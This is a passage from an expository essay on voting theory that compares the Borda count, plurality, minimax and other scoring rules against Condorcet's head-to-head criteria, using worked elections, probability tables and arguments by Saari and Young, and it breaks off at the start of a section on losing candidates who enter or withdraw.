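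Plurality elects the Condorcet loser with probability 0.018 in a committee of seven, the smallest in which it can happen. Colman and Pountney calculated this in 1978, as Kamwa (2019) reports in *On the Likelihood of the Borda Effect*. The first places must split 3, 2, 2, which has probability 630/2187, or 0.288. The four voters who do not rank the leader first must then all rank it last, which has probability 1/16. The product is 0.018.

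Lepelley, Pierron and Valognes (2000), in *Scoring rules, condorcet efficiency and social homogeneity*, computed the chance that each rule elects the Condorcet loser among 101 voters when there is one. Kamwa gives the limits for very large electorates under both models. His figures are probabilities over all elections, including those with no Condorcet loser.

| s | 101 voters, when a Condorcet loser exists | Large electorate, impartial culture | Large electorate, anonymous model |
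|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plurality) | 0.047 | 0.0338 | 0.0277 |
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.0217 | 0.0180 |
| 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.0115 | 0.0098 |
| 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.0042 | 0.0039 |
| 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 0.5 (Borda) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.0012 |
| 0.7 | 0.005 | 0.0042 | 0.0057 |
| 0.8 | 0.014 | 0.0115 | 0.0127 |
| 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.0217 | 0.0209 |
| 1 (antiplurality) | 0.045 | 0.0338 | 0.0295 |

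The figures for 101 voters fit the impartial culture model, under which about 91.2 per cent of large three-candidate elections have a Condorcet loser. Dividing Kamwa's second column by 0.912 gives 0.024, 0.013, 0.005 and 0.001 for s from 0.1 to 0.4, the same values as in the first column. The anonymous model, with its divisor of 15/16, would give 0.019 at s = 0.1. At the two ends, dividing by 0.912 gives 0.037, well below the first column's 0.047 and 0.045, probably because the count for 101 voters includes ties for first place, which are common when all points are whole numbers.

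Even plurality rule elects the Condorcet loser in fewer than one in twenty of the random elections that have one, and a rule with s = 0.4 does so in about one in a thousand. Diss and Gehrlein, in *Borda's Paradox with weighted scoring rules*, also find the highest probabilities for rules like plurality and antiplurality, and that some dependence among voters makes the paradoxes rarer under some rules but not all. The same is true in the table, where moving from impartial culture to the anonymous model lowers the figure for plurality but doubles it at s = 0.6.

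These are averages over imaginary electorates that treat all candidates alike, so they don't predict how often a real election goes wrong. Colman and Pountney also looked at survey data for the 1966 British general election. They found that the plurality winner in 15 of 261 three-way contests would have lost head-to-head to at least one rival, a milder fault than losing to both.

The zero at s = ½ is the only entry that doesn't depend on a model of how people vote. Borda's other advantages are less certain. Lepelley and colleagues found that ½ is the value most likely to agree with Condorcet's criteria only if voters act independently.

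### Is a rule close to Borda's almost as good?

The table suggests that rules improve steadily as s approaches ½ from either side. Doi and Nakamura asked whether this holds in each individual election. They say that one rule Condorcet-loser-dominates another if it elects a Condorcet loser only in profiles where the other does too, and in fewer of them. The Borda count dominates every other scoring rule because it never elects a Condorcet loser. Their 2026 theorem shows that no other scoring rule dominates any rule when there are three or more candidates.

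Compare plurality with s = 0.4. In Borda's election of 1784, plurality elects the Condorcet loser and the rule with s = 0.4 does not. Doi and Nakamura's construction also yields an election with the opposite result:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | X | Z | Y |
| 13 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Y | X | Z |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |
| 3 | Z | Y | X |

X loses to both Y and Z by 18 votes to 19, so it is the Condorcet loser. Plurality elects Y, which has 16 first places against 15 for X and 6 for Z. A rule that gives one point for first place and s = 0.4 for second is closer to Borda's than plurality is, but it elects X, with 17.4 points to 17.2 each for Y and Z. X passes Y because of its six second places, which plurality ignores. The same construction with 2,017 voters makes the rule with s = 0.499 elect a Condorcet loser.

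For more candidates, Doi and Nakamura build larger profiles out of smaller ones. To add a fourth candidate W, they first put W last on every ballot of a three-candidate profile like the one above. They then add three groups of ballots, each as large as that profile, in which X, Y and Z appear in every order equally often. W is third in one group, second in the next and first in the last. These groups leave the gaps between X, Y and Z unchanged and tie W with each of them head-to-head. One last ballot, ranking the candidates W, Z, Y, X, then makes X lose every head-to-head contest. If the profile is large enough, that ballot cannot change who wins under either rule.

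The theorem is consistent with the table. The table shows how often each rule fails, while dominance requires that one rule fail only in elections where the other also fails. The rule with s = 0.4 fails far less often than plurality, but it fails in some elections that plurality gets right. A committee that must choose between the two before seeing any ballots has good reason to prefer s = 0.4, at least if its voters resemble those in the models. But it cannot claim that s = 0.4 is at least as safe as plurality in every election, which is true only of s = ½.

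### Electing Condorcet winners is a different guarantee

A rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, when there is one, can still elect the Condorcet loser. Sasaki shows in *The Weighted Margin Rules and Condorcetian Criteria* that this is true of minimax, the rule that elects the candidate whose heaviest head-to-head defeat is the smallest. Minimax always elects a Condorcet winner because that candidate has no defeats. With three candidates, it also never elects a Condorcet loser, because if X loses to both Y and Z, at least one of Y and Z is undefeated.

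With four candidates, the other three can beat one another in a cycle. Take two voters for each of these six ballots, and a thirteenth voter who also has the first one:

- A, B, C, D
- B, C, A, D
- C, A, B, D
- D, A, B, C
- D, B, C, A
- D, C, A, B

D loses to each rival by 7 to 6. Among the others, A beats B by 9 to 4, B beats C by 9 to 4, and C beats A by 8 to 5. A's heaviest defeat is by 3 votes, B's and C's are by 5, and D's is by 1, so minimax elects D even though D loses every head-to-head contest.

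Sasaki places minimax and the Borda count in one family of rules, which score each candidate by sorting its head-to-head margins by size and taking a weighted sum. The Borda count weights all the margins equally, and minimax puts all the weight on the worst one. Sasaki proves that minimax is the only member of the family that always elects a Condorcet winner, whatever the number of candidates. The equal weights prevent the Borda count from electing a Condorcet loser, because that candidate's margins are all negative and so is their average. Minimax uses only the worst margin, so its score doesn't depend on whether the others are negative too.

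The two requirements are therefore separate. Lahiri (2023) observes in *Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives* that plurality rule meets neither, while the Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser but can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. In the thirteen-voter election, which has no Condorcet winner, the Borda scores are 21 for A, 20 for B, 19 for C and 18 for D.

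## Does the lowest Borda score identify the right loser?

D's last place in that thirteen-voter election was not guaranteed. A Condorcet loser scores below the average, but another candidate can score lower still, which is the weak Borda paradox. With three candidates it takes at least five voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | A | C | B |

With five voters, C scores 8, A scores 4 and B scores 3, so B is the Borda loser. But three of the voters rank A last, so A is a majority loser and also loses to both B and C by 3 votes to 2.

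B finishes behind A because all five voters prefer C to B, while two of them prefer A to C. A therefore gets four votes in total, two in each of its contests, and B gets three, all against A.

The same reasoning gives an exact condition for three candidates. Let X be the Condorcet loser, Y the candidate who beats only X, and Z the candidate who beats both. Write a for Y's margin over X, b for Z's margin over X, and c for Z's margin over Y. On the scale that adds up margins, X has −a − b and Y has a − c, so X finishes ahead of Y exactly when

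c > 2a + b.

In the five-voter election, a and b are 1 and c is 5. The condition holds only if Y loses heavily and X loses fairly narrowly. Since c cannot exceed the number of voters, a candidate who loses both contests by two to one or worse always finishes last or ties for last.

The gap in points can still be large. If 51 voters rank the candidates C, B, A and 50 rank them A, C, B, then A scores 100 and B scores 51, so a recount that moved a few ballots would not change who comes last.

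### Second out of ten

Adding candidates doesn't stop the lowest Borda score from missing a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest. Suppose there are four candidates and 22 voters. Ten voters rank A first, C second, and D and E last. The other 12 rank C first, D and E next, and A last. Each group splits evenly on the order of D and E. C scores 56, A scores 30, and D and E score 23 each. A has the second-highest score despite losing every head-to-head contest 12 to 10.

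The construction works for any number of candidates. A and C keep their places, and the other m − 2 candidates take turns in the places that D and E shared. If k voters put A first and k + m − 2 put A last, A finishes second whenever k is greater than (m − 1)(m − 2)/2. With ten candidates, k = 40 gives groups of 40 and 48 voters. C has 752 points, A has 360 and the other eight have 356 each, although A loses every head-to-head contest 40 to 48.

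A candidate can avoid the lowest Borda score even when a very large majority ranks it last. Suppose that 89 of 100 voters rank A last out of ten candidates and B ninth, and the other 11 rank A first and B last. A scores 99 and B scores 89, so B finishes last. With m candidates, A cannot finish ahead of anyone once the share of voters ranking it last reaches (m − 1)/m, which is two thirds with three candidates and nine tenths with ten. That is because a voter who doesn't rank A last gives it at most m − 1 points, and a voter who does gives every rival at least one.

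### Turning the ballots upside down

If every voter reverses their ballot, a candidate with T points ends up with n(m − 1) − T, so the Borda winner becomes the Borda loser. The Condorcet winner also becomes the Condorcet loser. Reversing the ballots in an election where the Borda count fails to put the Condorcet loser last therefore gives an election where it fails to elect the Condorcet winner. The five-voter election becomes three ballots of A, B, C and two of B, C, A. A now beats both rivals head-to-head, but B wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6.

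Switching to another scoring rule cannot remove the problem. If some scoring rule always placed the Condorcet loser last, then applying it to reversed ballots and reversing the resulting ranking would give a scoring rule that always elected the Condorcet winner. Young and Levenglick's 1978 theorem rules this out because scoring rules satisfy consistency.

A single election can even defeat all the rules for three candidates together. Diss and Tlidi use one with 85 voters:

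| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | A | B | C |
| 15 | A | C | B |
| 20 | C | A | B |
| 5 | C | B | A |
| 10 | B | C | A |
| 10 | B | A | C |

C loses to A by 35 to 50 and to B by 40 to 45. With one point for a first place and s points for a second, A scores 40 + 30s, C scores 25 + 25s and B scores 20 + 30s. B is alone in last place for every s below 1 and ties with C at s = 1. Condorcet used an example with 81 voters to criticize Borda's choice of winner, and if those voters' rankings are reversed, the lowest Borda score again goes to someone other than the candidate who loses both head-to-head contests.

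Merlin, Tataru and Valognes (2000), in *On the likelihood of Condorcet's profiles*, calculated that in large electorates under impartial culture, all scoring rules elect the same candidate and a different one is the Condorcet winner in 1.8 per cent of three-candidate elections. Reversing every ballot turns winners into losers, so the same percentage applies to elections in which every scoring rule gives its lowest score to the same candidate and a different one is the Condorcet loser.

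Majority losers are easier to identify. Antiplurality, which counts last places, always puts a majority loser at the bottom, because nobody else can have as many last places. With three candidates, it is the only scoring rule that does so. Any other rule gives 1 point for first place, s < 1 for second and 0 for last. Suppose k + 1 voters rank the candidates C, B, A and k voters rank them A, C, B. A is the majority loser, but A has k points and B has s(k + 1), so A finishes ahead of B when k is greater than s/(1 − s). Under the Borda count, where s = ½, this first happens at k = 2, which gives the five-voter election. At s = 0.9 it takes 21 voters.

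Antiplurality buys this at a price, since it can elect a Condorcet loser whom few voters rank last.

### How often does the Borda count miss the loser?

Most published calculations report a rule's Condorcet efficiency, the probability that it elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. The two random-ballot models treat a ranking and its reverse alike, so the Borda count's Condorcet efficiency is also the probability that it puts the Condorcet loser last when there is one. Reversing every ballot turns the candidate with the most first places into the one with the most last places, so plurality's probability of electing the Condorcet winner equals antiplurality's probability of putting the Condorcet loser last, and vice versa.

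Gehrlein and Lepelley (2018), in *The Significant Impact of Abstentions on Election Outcomes*, give the figures for three candidates, and El Ouafdi, Lepelley and Smaoui (2020), in *Probabilities of electoral outcomes*, computed them for four. Reversed, they give the probability that each rule puts the Condorcet loser last in a large electorate:

| Rule | Three candidates, impartial culture | Three candidates, anonymous model | Four candidates, anonymous model |
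|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 90.1% | 91.1% | 87.1% |
| Antiplurality | 75.7% | 88.1% | 74.3% |
| Plurality | 75.7% | 63.0% | 55.2% |

The Borda count is still subject to the weak paradox, which occurs in 9.9 per cent of three-candidate elections with a Condorcet loser under impartial culture and 8.9 per cent under the anonymous model. With four candidates the rate is 12.9 per cent. As a share of all three-candidate elections, the rates are 9.0 per cent under impartial culture and one in twelve under the anonymous model. Merlin and his colleagues' figure of 1.8 per cent is a fifth of the 9.0 per cent under impartial culture, so about a fifth of the Borda count's mistakes there are ones that every scoring rule makes.

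Antiplurality nearly matches the Borda count under the anonymous model with three candidates because majority losers are common there. El Ouafdi and his colleagues report that some candidate has a majority of first places in 56 per cent of these elections, so by reversal 56 per cent have a majority loser, whom antiplurality always identifies. With four candidates the share drops to 2 per cent, and antiplurality falls well behind the Borda count. The Borda count also identifies majority losers more reliably than the five-voter election suggests. In four-candidate elections with a majority loser, it puts that candidate last 99.8 per cent of the time.

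Kamwa's "weak Borda effect" is a different measure with a confusingly similar name. It occurs when the winner loses head-to-head to exactly one rival, and Kamwa gives it a probability of 17.8 per cent for the Borda count under impartial culture. About half of that comes from cycles, in which every candidate loses to someone. The rest comes from the 9.0 per cent of elections in which the Borda count fails to elect a Condorcet winner.

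For more candidates there are simulations. Vandercruyssen (1999), in *Analysis of voting procedures in one-seat elections*, generated 10,000 elections with 25 random voters for each number of candidates from 2 to 20. He counted how often each rule elected the Condorcet winner without a tie. Reversed, his results show how often each rule leaves the Condorcet loser alone in last place:

| Candidates | Elections with a Condorcet loser | Borda | Antiplurality | Plurality |
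|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.8% | 87.9% | 73.6% | 66.8% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 75.5% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 41.1% |
| 7 | 63.9% | 82.2% | 42.8% | 26.7% |
| 10 | 52.5% | 82.4% | 34.4% | 15.2% |
| 20 | 33.4% | 83.6% | 19.3% | 0.0% |

The Borda count's success rate drops a little at first and then stays between 81 and 84 per cent. Plurality's falls sharply because, with only 25 first places among 20 candidates, several candidates usually get none, so last place is nearly always a tie. If ties count as successes, the Borda figures rise to 94.3 per cent for three candidates and 85.0 for twenty. Samuel Merrill's 1984 simulations, which Vandercruyssen reprints, gave figures between those from the two ways of counting ties, at 90.8 per cent for three candidates and 84.3 for ten.

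### One mistake at a time

With three candidates, the Borda count never ranks the Condorcet winner last or the Condorcet loser first. If the Condorcet loser comes second, the Condorcet winner must therefore be first, as C is in the five-voter election. So when there is a complete head-to-head order, the Borda ranking either matches it, swaps the top two or swaps the bottom two.

In *Which Scoring Rule Maximizes Condorcet Efficiency?*, Cervone, Gehrlein and Zwicker derived formulas for a large electorate under the anonymous model. These give a probability of 37/45 for a complete match and 41/45 for the right winner, so swapping the top two candidates and swapping the bottom two each have a probability of 4/45. When the Borda loser is wrong, the winner is still right, so the error does less harm if the election was only meant to fill one post.

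In this model, the Borda count (s = ½) is the best scoring rule for matching the whole order and for putting any given pair in the order that the majority prefers. For electing Condorcet winners, the best value is s = 0.37. Reversing the ballots shows that s = 0.63 is best for putting Condorcet losers last, which it does in 92.5 per cent of cases against the Borda count's 91.1. But s = 0.63 also elects the Condorcet loser in about 0.2 per cent of elections, which the Borda count never does. A committee would have to accept that risk for a small gain, and the gain disappears under impartial culture, where the Borda count is best.

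All these figures assume that everyone votes. Gehrlein and Lepelley mainly studied what happens when some people don't vote, comparing the result among those who voted with the preferences of the whole electorate. If a random 40 per cent vote, the Borda count elects the whole electorate's Condorcet winner in 60.7 per cent of cases under impartial culture and 56.0 per cent under the anonymous model. It ranks the whole electorate's Condorcet loser last equally often.

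Even the guarantee against electing a Condorcet loser covers only the ballots cast. At 40 per cent turnout, the Borda winner is the whole electorate's Condorcet loser in 11.4 per cent of cases under impartial culture and 15.3 per cent under the anonymous model. Impartial culture exaggerates the danger because it produces many near-ties, which a random sample easily reverses. Where one candidate trails by a wide margin and turnout doesn't depend on preferences, a large sample will have the same loser.

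### Is B's last place a mistake?

A defender of the Borda count can reply that the result of the five-voter election is not a mistake. Everyone ranks B below C, so no voter has a reason to choose B while C is available. Removing B would also leave every voter's favourite on the list, whereas A is the favourite of two voters.

Vandercruyssen makes the matching argument about winners. In his example, five voters rank the candidates a, b, c, d, two rank them b, c, d, a, and two rank them b, d, c, a. A majority puts a first, but the other four voters put it last. Everyone ranks b first or second, and he thinks b has the broader support. If we reverse these ballots, b is third or last on every ballot and scores 5 points, while the majority loser a is first on four ballots and scores 12.

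Anyone who accepts his judgement about the winner should also accept b's last place in the reversed election, unless they think that winning and losing call for different standards. One reason to think so is that a group may want its winner to have broad support and also want protection from a candidate whom most members reject. Borda excluded A in 1784 because a majority preferred each rival to A, and that reason applies equally to A in the five-voter election.

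The critic objects that this defence uses voters' rankings of C to settle a question about A and B. Three of the five voters prefer B to A, which puts A one point behind B. But two voters prefer A to C and none prefers B to C, so A gains two points on B and finishes one point ahead. The critic thinks the rankings of C have no bearing on whether the group prefers A or B, while the defender thinks they show how far down the list each candidate belongs.

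I don't think the ballots can settle this, because the two sides want last place to show different things. If the group wants to know which candidate it could most easily do without, given the others, B is a reasonable answer. If it wants to know which candidate would lose to every other candidate one-on-one, the answer is A, and the Borda ranking is the wrong way to find that candidate.

### What a low score proves

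A candidate whose Borda score is at or below the average can't be the Condorcet winner, and one whose score is below n/2 must be the Condorcet loser. The score is the sum of the candidate's votes in every head-to-head contest, so a total below n/2 means that it got less than half the votes in each contest and lost them all. This threshold is hard to reach. With 21 voters and three candidates, as in Borda's election of 1784, a score of 10 or less proves that a candidate is the Condorcet loser, while a score from 11 to 21 proves only that it isn't the Condorcet winner. A scored 16, so we need the head-to-head counts to show that it lost both contests.

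Between n/2 and the average, even the lowest score in the election leaves the candidate's record open. Take ten voters and four candidates:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Z | L | X | Y |
| 3 | Z | L | Y | X |
| 2 | X | Y | Z | L |
| 2 | Y | X | Z | L |

Z scores 22, X and Y score 13 each, and L scores 12. L is the Borda loser, but it beats both X and Y by 6 to 4. It comes last because all ten voters prefer Z to it. The four totals alone don't reveal that L won two of its three head-to-head contests, but the ballots do.

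## Why can the Borda count pass over a majority's first choice?

Reversing every ballot in the five-voter election that B lost gives three voters who rank the candidates A, B, C and two who rank them B, C, A. B then wins with a Borda score of 7, against 6 for A and 2 for C, even though three of the five voters put A first.

A gets three of the five votes against each rival, for a Borda score of six. B gets only two votes against A but all five against C, so it wins with a score of seven.

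Barnett points out that the Borda count therefore violates the majority criterion, which requires a candidate with more than half of the first-place votes to win. Barnett also notes that Condorcet never gave an example of this violation. Reversing the earlier ten-candidate election gives a case in which 89 of 100 voters rank A first and B still wins.

Plurality rule always elects a majority's first choice, and some other scoring rules also elect A in the five-voter election. With the score vector (1, s, 0), A gets 3 points and B gets 2 + 3s, so A wins whenever s is below ⅓. A critic could conclude that the Borda count merely gives too many points for second place.

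### Condorcet's 81 voters

Condorcet's example of 1785 blocks that way out, because no choice of points helps his majority candidate.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | B | C |
| 1 | A | C | B |
| 10 | C | A | B |
| 29 | B | A | C |
| 10 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | B | A |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. B beats C by 69 to 12.

| Candidate | First places | Second places | Third places | Borda score | Score under (1, s, 0) |
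|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 39 | 11 | 101 | 31 + 39s |
| B | 39 | 31 | 11 | 109 | 39 + 31s |
| C | 11 | 11 | 59 | 33 | 11 + 11s |

B leads A by 8 − 8s points, which is positive for every s below 1. At s = 1 (antiplurality), A and B tie on 70, so no scoring rule elects A alone. A and B have the same number of last places, and their first-place and second-place counts are swapped, so any rule that gives more points for a first place than for a second ranks B above A.

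A beats B by 41 votes to 40 but has the lower Borda score. A and B are ranked next to each other on 70 of the 81 ballots, and A leads 40 to 30 on those. The other 11 ballots rank C between them, and ten of these put B on top. Under the Borda count, each of these 11 ballots gives the higher-ranked of the two a two-point lead instead of one, so A gains 40 + 2 = 42 points over B, while B gains 30 + 20 = 50 over A. If C were removed from every ballot, A would win by one vote.

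Condorcet's example used far more voters than necessary. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, report that eleven is the smallest number of voters for which every scoring rule can elect the same candidate even though another beats every rival head to head. Suppose four voters rank the candidates A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, two rank them B, A, C and two rank them C, A, B. A beats both rivals by 6 to 5. But A has four first places and four second places, while B has five and four. If a first place earns one point, a second place s points and a third place none, B wins by one point whatever s is.

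With as few as five voters, every scoring rule can tie a candidate with a rival whom a majority ranks lower. If two voters rank the candidates A, B, C and the other three rank them B, A, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats both B and C by 3 to 2. A and B still tie under any scoring rule because each has two first places, two second places and one last place.

### Consistency or the Condorcet winner

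Scoring rules share this fault because they add up points, and adding up points is also what makes them consistent. If A wins in each of two wards, A wins in the town. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, the research report that came before their 1978 article, proved that no rule of any kind can be consistent and always elect the Condorcet winner. Brandt and colleagues give a proof with nine voters, in two groups:

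| Group | Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | A | B | C |
| One | 2 | B | C | A |
| One | 2 | C | A | B |
| Two | 2 | A | C | B |
| Two | 1 | C | A | B |

The majority preferences of the six voters in group one form a cycle, with each majority 4 to 2. The rule must elect at least one candidate from this group's votes. Suppose A is among the winners. (If the rule elects only B or C, the same argument works after rotating the names around the cycle in both groups.) In group two, A beats C by 2 to 1 and B by 3 to 0, so a rule that respects Condorcet winners elects A alone. Consistency then requires A to win alone among all nine voters. But in the pooled election C beats both A and B by 5 to 4, so C is the Condorcet winner.

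The Borda count stays consistent here and elects A, with 11 points against 10 for C and 6 for B, although five of the nine voters prefer C to A. A Condorcet rule elects C, so A loses when the two groups are combined, even though A won in the group of three and was a winner among the other six.

Maskin thinks consistency is a very strong demand, but the proof that it conflicts with Condorcet's principle uses only a mild case of it, in which the new voters have a clear majority favourite who was already winning. *Extensions of the Young and Levenglick result about the inconsistency of Condorcet* (Jimeno, García and Pérez, 2011) shows that the conflict remains when consistency is replaced with weaker conditions, which require only that a winner keep winning when new voters arrive for whom it is a very good candidate. Brandt and colleagues used a computer search to bring the number of voters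 needed for the conflict down to eight, and showed that with seven or fewer some rule satisfies both requirements. If the rule must also treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, five voters are enough.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that when there are four or more candidates, every rule that always elects Condorcet winners sometimes gives a single voter a better result for staying at home. Later work found a case with only 12 voters. This cannot happen under the Borda count, because a ballot gives more points to the candidates it ranks higher and so never helps a candidate overtake one the voter prefers. With three candidates, a rule that always elects Condorcet winners can avoid the problem too. Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, does so if it breaks ties in a fixed order.

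Young and Levenglick kept part of consistency in a different way, by applying it to whole rankings. If two groups of voters produce the same complete ranking, the combined electorate must produce it too, but if the groups agree only on the winner, the condition doesn't apply. They also require that no candidate be ranked immediately above another whom a majority prefers. Only one rule meets these conditions and treats all candidates equally, and John Kemeny had proposed it in 1959. For each possible ranking, it counts the head-to-head votes that agree with that ranking, then chooses the ranking with the highest count.

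In the nine-voter election, group one has a three-way tie between the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, while group two's ranking is A, C, B. The groups share no ranking, so the pooled result can be C, A, B, which agrees with 17 of the 27 head-to-head votes. This is little help to a town that only needs to elect a mayor, because A loses despite tying for first in group one and coming first in group two.

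### Which ballots should cancel out?

The mathematician Donald Saari argues that when the two methods disagree, the flaw is in the majority result. In *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (1999), he asks which sets of ballots amount to a tie and so should not affect the result. One is a ballot together with its reverse, such as A, B, C and C, B, A. Another is a cycle of three ballots, such as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, in which every candidate takes each place once.

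| Method | A ballot and its reverse cancel | A cycle of ballots cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head majorities | Yes | No |
| Scoring rules other than Borda | No | Yes |
| Borda count | Yes | Yes |

The right-hand column follows from consistency if the rule treats all voters equally and all candidates equally. Such a rule must produce a tie on a perfect cycle, and under consistency, adding a tied group to an electorate leaves its winners unchanged. In the nine-voter proof, the six voters in group one form two perfect cycles, so removing them doesn't change the winner, and the remaining three voters elect A.

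Condorcet's 81 ballots contain ten copies of the cycle A, B, C; B, C, A; C, A, B, and one copy of the cycle that runs the other way, A, C, B; C, B, A; B, A, C. Taking out these 33 ballots leaves 48:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A | B | C |
| 28 | B | A | C |

Now B beats A by 28 to 20, and every remaining ballot ranks C last. The 33 cancelled ballots gave each candidate 33 points, so the Borda scores fall to 76 for B, 68 for A and 0 for C, and B's lead is still 8. A's majority of one came from the cancelled ballots, 21 of which ranked A above B and 12 B above A. Saari concludes that the example shows a weakness in Condorcet's method, not Borda's.

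Saari's general method works on the margins rather than on particular ballots. Around the circle from A to B to C and back to A, A's margin over B is 1, B's over C is 57, and C's over A is −39, for an average of 6⅓. Saari treats this average as the cyclic part of the vote and subtracts it from each margin. This leaves B ahead of A by 5⅓, A ahead of C by 45⅓, and B ahead of C by 50⅔. The first two margins now add up to the third, and together they give the Borda order B, A, C. This always works with three candidates. The subtraction lowers one of each candidate's margins by the average and raises the other by the same amount, so the candidate's Borda score doesn't change.

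Cancelling only the reversed ballots gives a very different picture. Condorcet's electorate has 12 such pairs, and without them 57 voters remain:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | A | B | C |
| 19 | B | A | C |
| 9 | B | C | A |

The 57 ballots contain no complete cycle to remove. A has more than half of the first places and beats B by 29 to 28, but the Borda count elects B by 85 points to 77. Somebody who accepts both kinds of cancellation must still choose B, because the 57 ballots and the 48 ballots come from the same 81 by deletions that are supposed to be harmless. The principle about cycles can therefore overrule a majority even when no ballots form a complete cycle. Its appeal comes from a perfectly symmetrical deadlock among three voters, which is weak support for such a strong consequence.

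Saari also proposes a reason why majorities go wrong. The ballots A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B produce majorities of 2 to 1 for A over B, B over C and C over A. Three irrational voters could produce the same majorities if two of them preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and the third held the opposite view on every pair. He argues that the natural result is a cycle for the irrational voters and a tie for the original three. Majority voting can't distinguish the two cases, so in effect it drops the assumption that each voter has a consistent ranking.

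This diagnosis is less convincing than the cancellation argument. The Borda score is a sum of head-to-head votes, so the Borda count can't distinguish the two groups either and produces a tie for both. If a cycle were the right answer for the irrational voters, the Borda count would be wrong about them.

Condorcet's defenders can also reply that Saari criticises majorities taken one pair at a time, whereas Condorcet's proposal can be read as a choice between whole rankings. Under this reading, which Kemeny later stated as a rule, the winning ranking is the one that agrees with the most head-to-head votes, and the same votes give a coherent answer. In the 81-voter election, the ranking A, B, C agrees with 41 + 60 + 69 = 170 of the 243 head-to-head votes. The ranking B, A, C agrees with 169, and no other ranking agrees with more than 130. When three voters' preferences form a perfect cycle,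 the rule produces a tie between three consistent rankings, not a circular order.

On this reading, a cycle of ballots isn't neutral. Removing the ballots A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B takes two votes from the view that A is better than B and only one from the opposite view. Removing a ballot and its reverse takes one vote from each side of every pair, so both camps can agree to it. Barberà and Bossert find the same boundary using separate judgements instead of ballots. Majority rule and the Borda count both let opposite judgements about the same pair cancel, but only the Borda count also lets judgements about different pairs cancel.

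Saari therefore has to assume that a vote is meant to measure how high each candidate stands across the ballots, so that three candidates who each have one first, one second and one third place are tied. His opponents assume that it is meant to find the ranking with the most support in pairwise comparisons, so that a cycle of ballots is evidence about A and B and there is no reason to discard it. Neither assumption follows from the ballots. Saari shows that anyone who rejects Borda's winner in the 81-voter election must also give up cancelling cycles, and with it consistency, but he doesn't show that this is a mistake.

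### If there is a best candidate to find

The dispute looks different if voters are trying to identify a fact, as Condorcet thought they were. He assumed that one decision really is the best for society and that voters are more often right than wrong about it. He argued that a candidate who beats every other one-on-one is then most likely to be the best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, showed that this isn't strictly true and that Borda's rule sometimes gives the better estimate.

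Suppose that the candidates have a true order, with every order equally likely before the vote. On each pair each voter is right with probability p, which is more than ½, and all these judgements are independent. If a given ranking is the true one, every head-to-head vote that agrees with it had probability p, and every vote against it had probability 1 − p. Write r for p/(1 − p). The probability that a particular ranking is true, given the votes, is then proportional to

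r^k,

where k is the number of head-to-head votes that agree with it. Since r is greater than 1, the most likely ranking is the one with the largest k, which is Kemeny's. Young credits Condorcet with this rule for finding the most likely ranking.

The most likely best candidate is a separate question. A could be best because the true order is A, B, C or because it is A, C, B, so we have to add the two probabilities. In the 81-voter election, the chance that each candidate is best is proportional to:

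- r^170 + r^113 for A
- r^169 + r^130 for B
- r^74 + r^73 for C

When voters are barely better than chance, r is just above 1, and r^k is close to 1 + k(r − 1). The candidate with the largest sum of exponents is then the most likely to be best. The sums are 283 for A, 299 for B and 147 for C, and each equals twice the candidate's Borda score plus 81. A's score is doubled because A's head-to-head votes count in both of the rankings that put A first. Each vote between B and C agrees with exactly one of those rankings, so these votes add 81, one for each voter. The same reasoning applies to the sums for B and C. With more candidates the multiplier changes, but the constant is still the same for every candidate, so the order is always the Borda order.

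When voters are reliable, r is large and the single highest power outweighs everything else. A has it, with r^170. Here are the probabilities of being best:

| Probability of judging a pair correctly | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 47.8% | 50.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.52 | 51.2% | 48.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.60 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0.0% |

B is more likely to be the best candidate when voters judge each pair correctly less than about 51.5 per cent of the time. Above that, the head-to-head results decide. The range that favours the Borda count is narrow, and it depends on the size of the electorate. In the five-voter election that opened this section, the limit is 59.4 per cent. With 100 times as many voters and preferences in the same proportions, it falls to 50.1 per cent. Many votes together give strong evidence about each pair even if each voter knows little, and then a narrow majority for A over B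 is better evidence about A and B than their records against C.

So Young's result supports the Borda count for small groups of poorly informed judges, but gives a large electorate much less reason to use it. The result also assumes that voters make their mistakes independently. If many voters rely on the same newspaper, their votes provide less evidence than the same number of independent votes, and the calculation overstates how quickly the majorities become trustworthy. When voters want different things, there may be no true order to estimate, and then the result supports neither method.

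Similarly, if voters are only slightly better than chance, the candidate with the lowest Borda score is the most likely to be the worst, because it has the most head-to-head votes against it. In the earlier election, three voters rank the candidates C, B, A and two rank them A, C, B. B is the Borda loser, and A is the Condorcet loser, whom three of the five voters rank last. If each voter is right about a pair 55 per cent of the time, B is the worst candidate with probability 44 per cent and A with probability 40 per cent. Once voters are right more than 59.4 per cent of the time, A is more likely than B to be the worst.

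## What changes when a losing candidate enters or withdraws?

A candidate with no chance of winning can still decide a Borda election by standing or by dropping out. Take seven voters and four candidates:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C | X |
| 2 | B | C | X | A |
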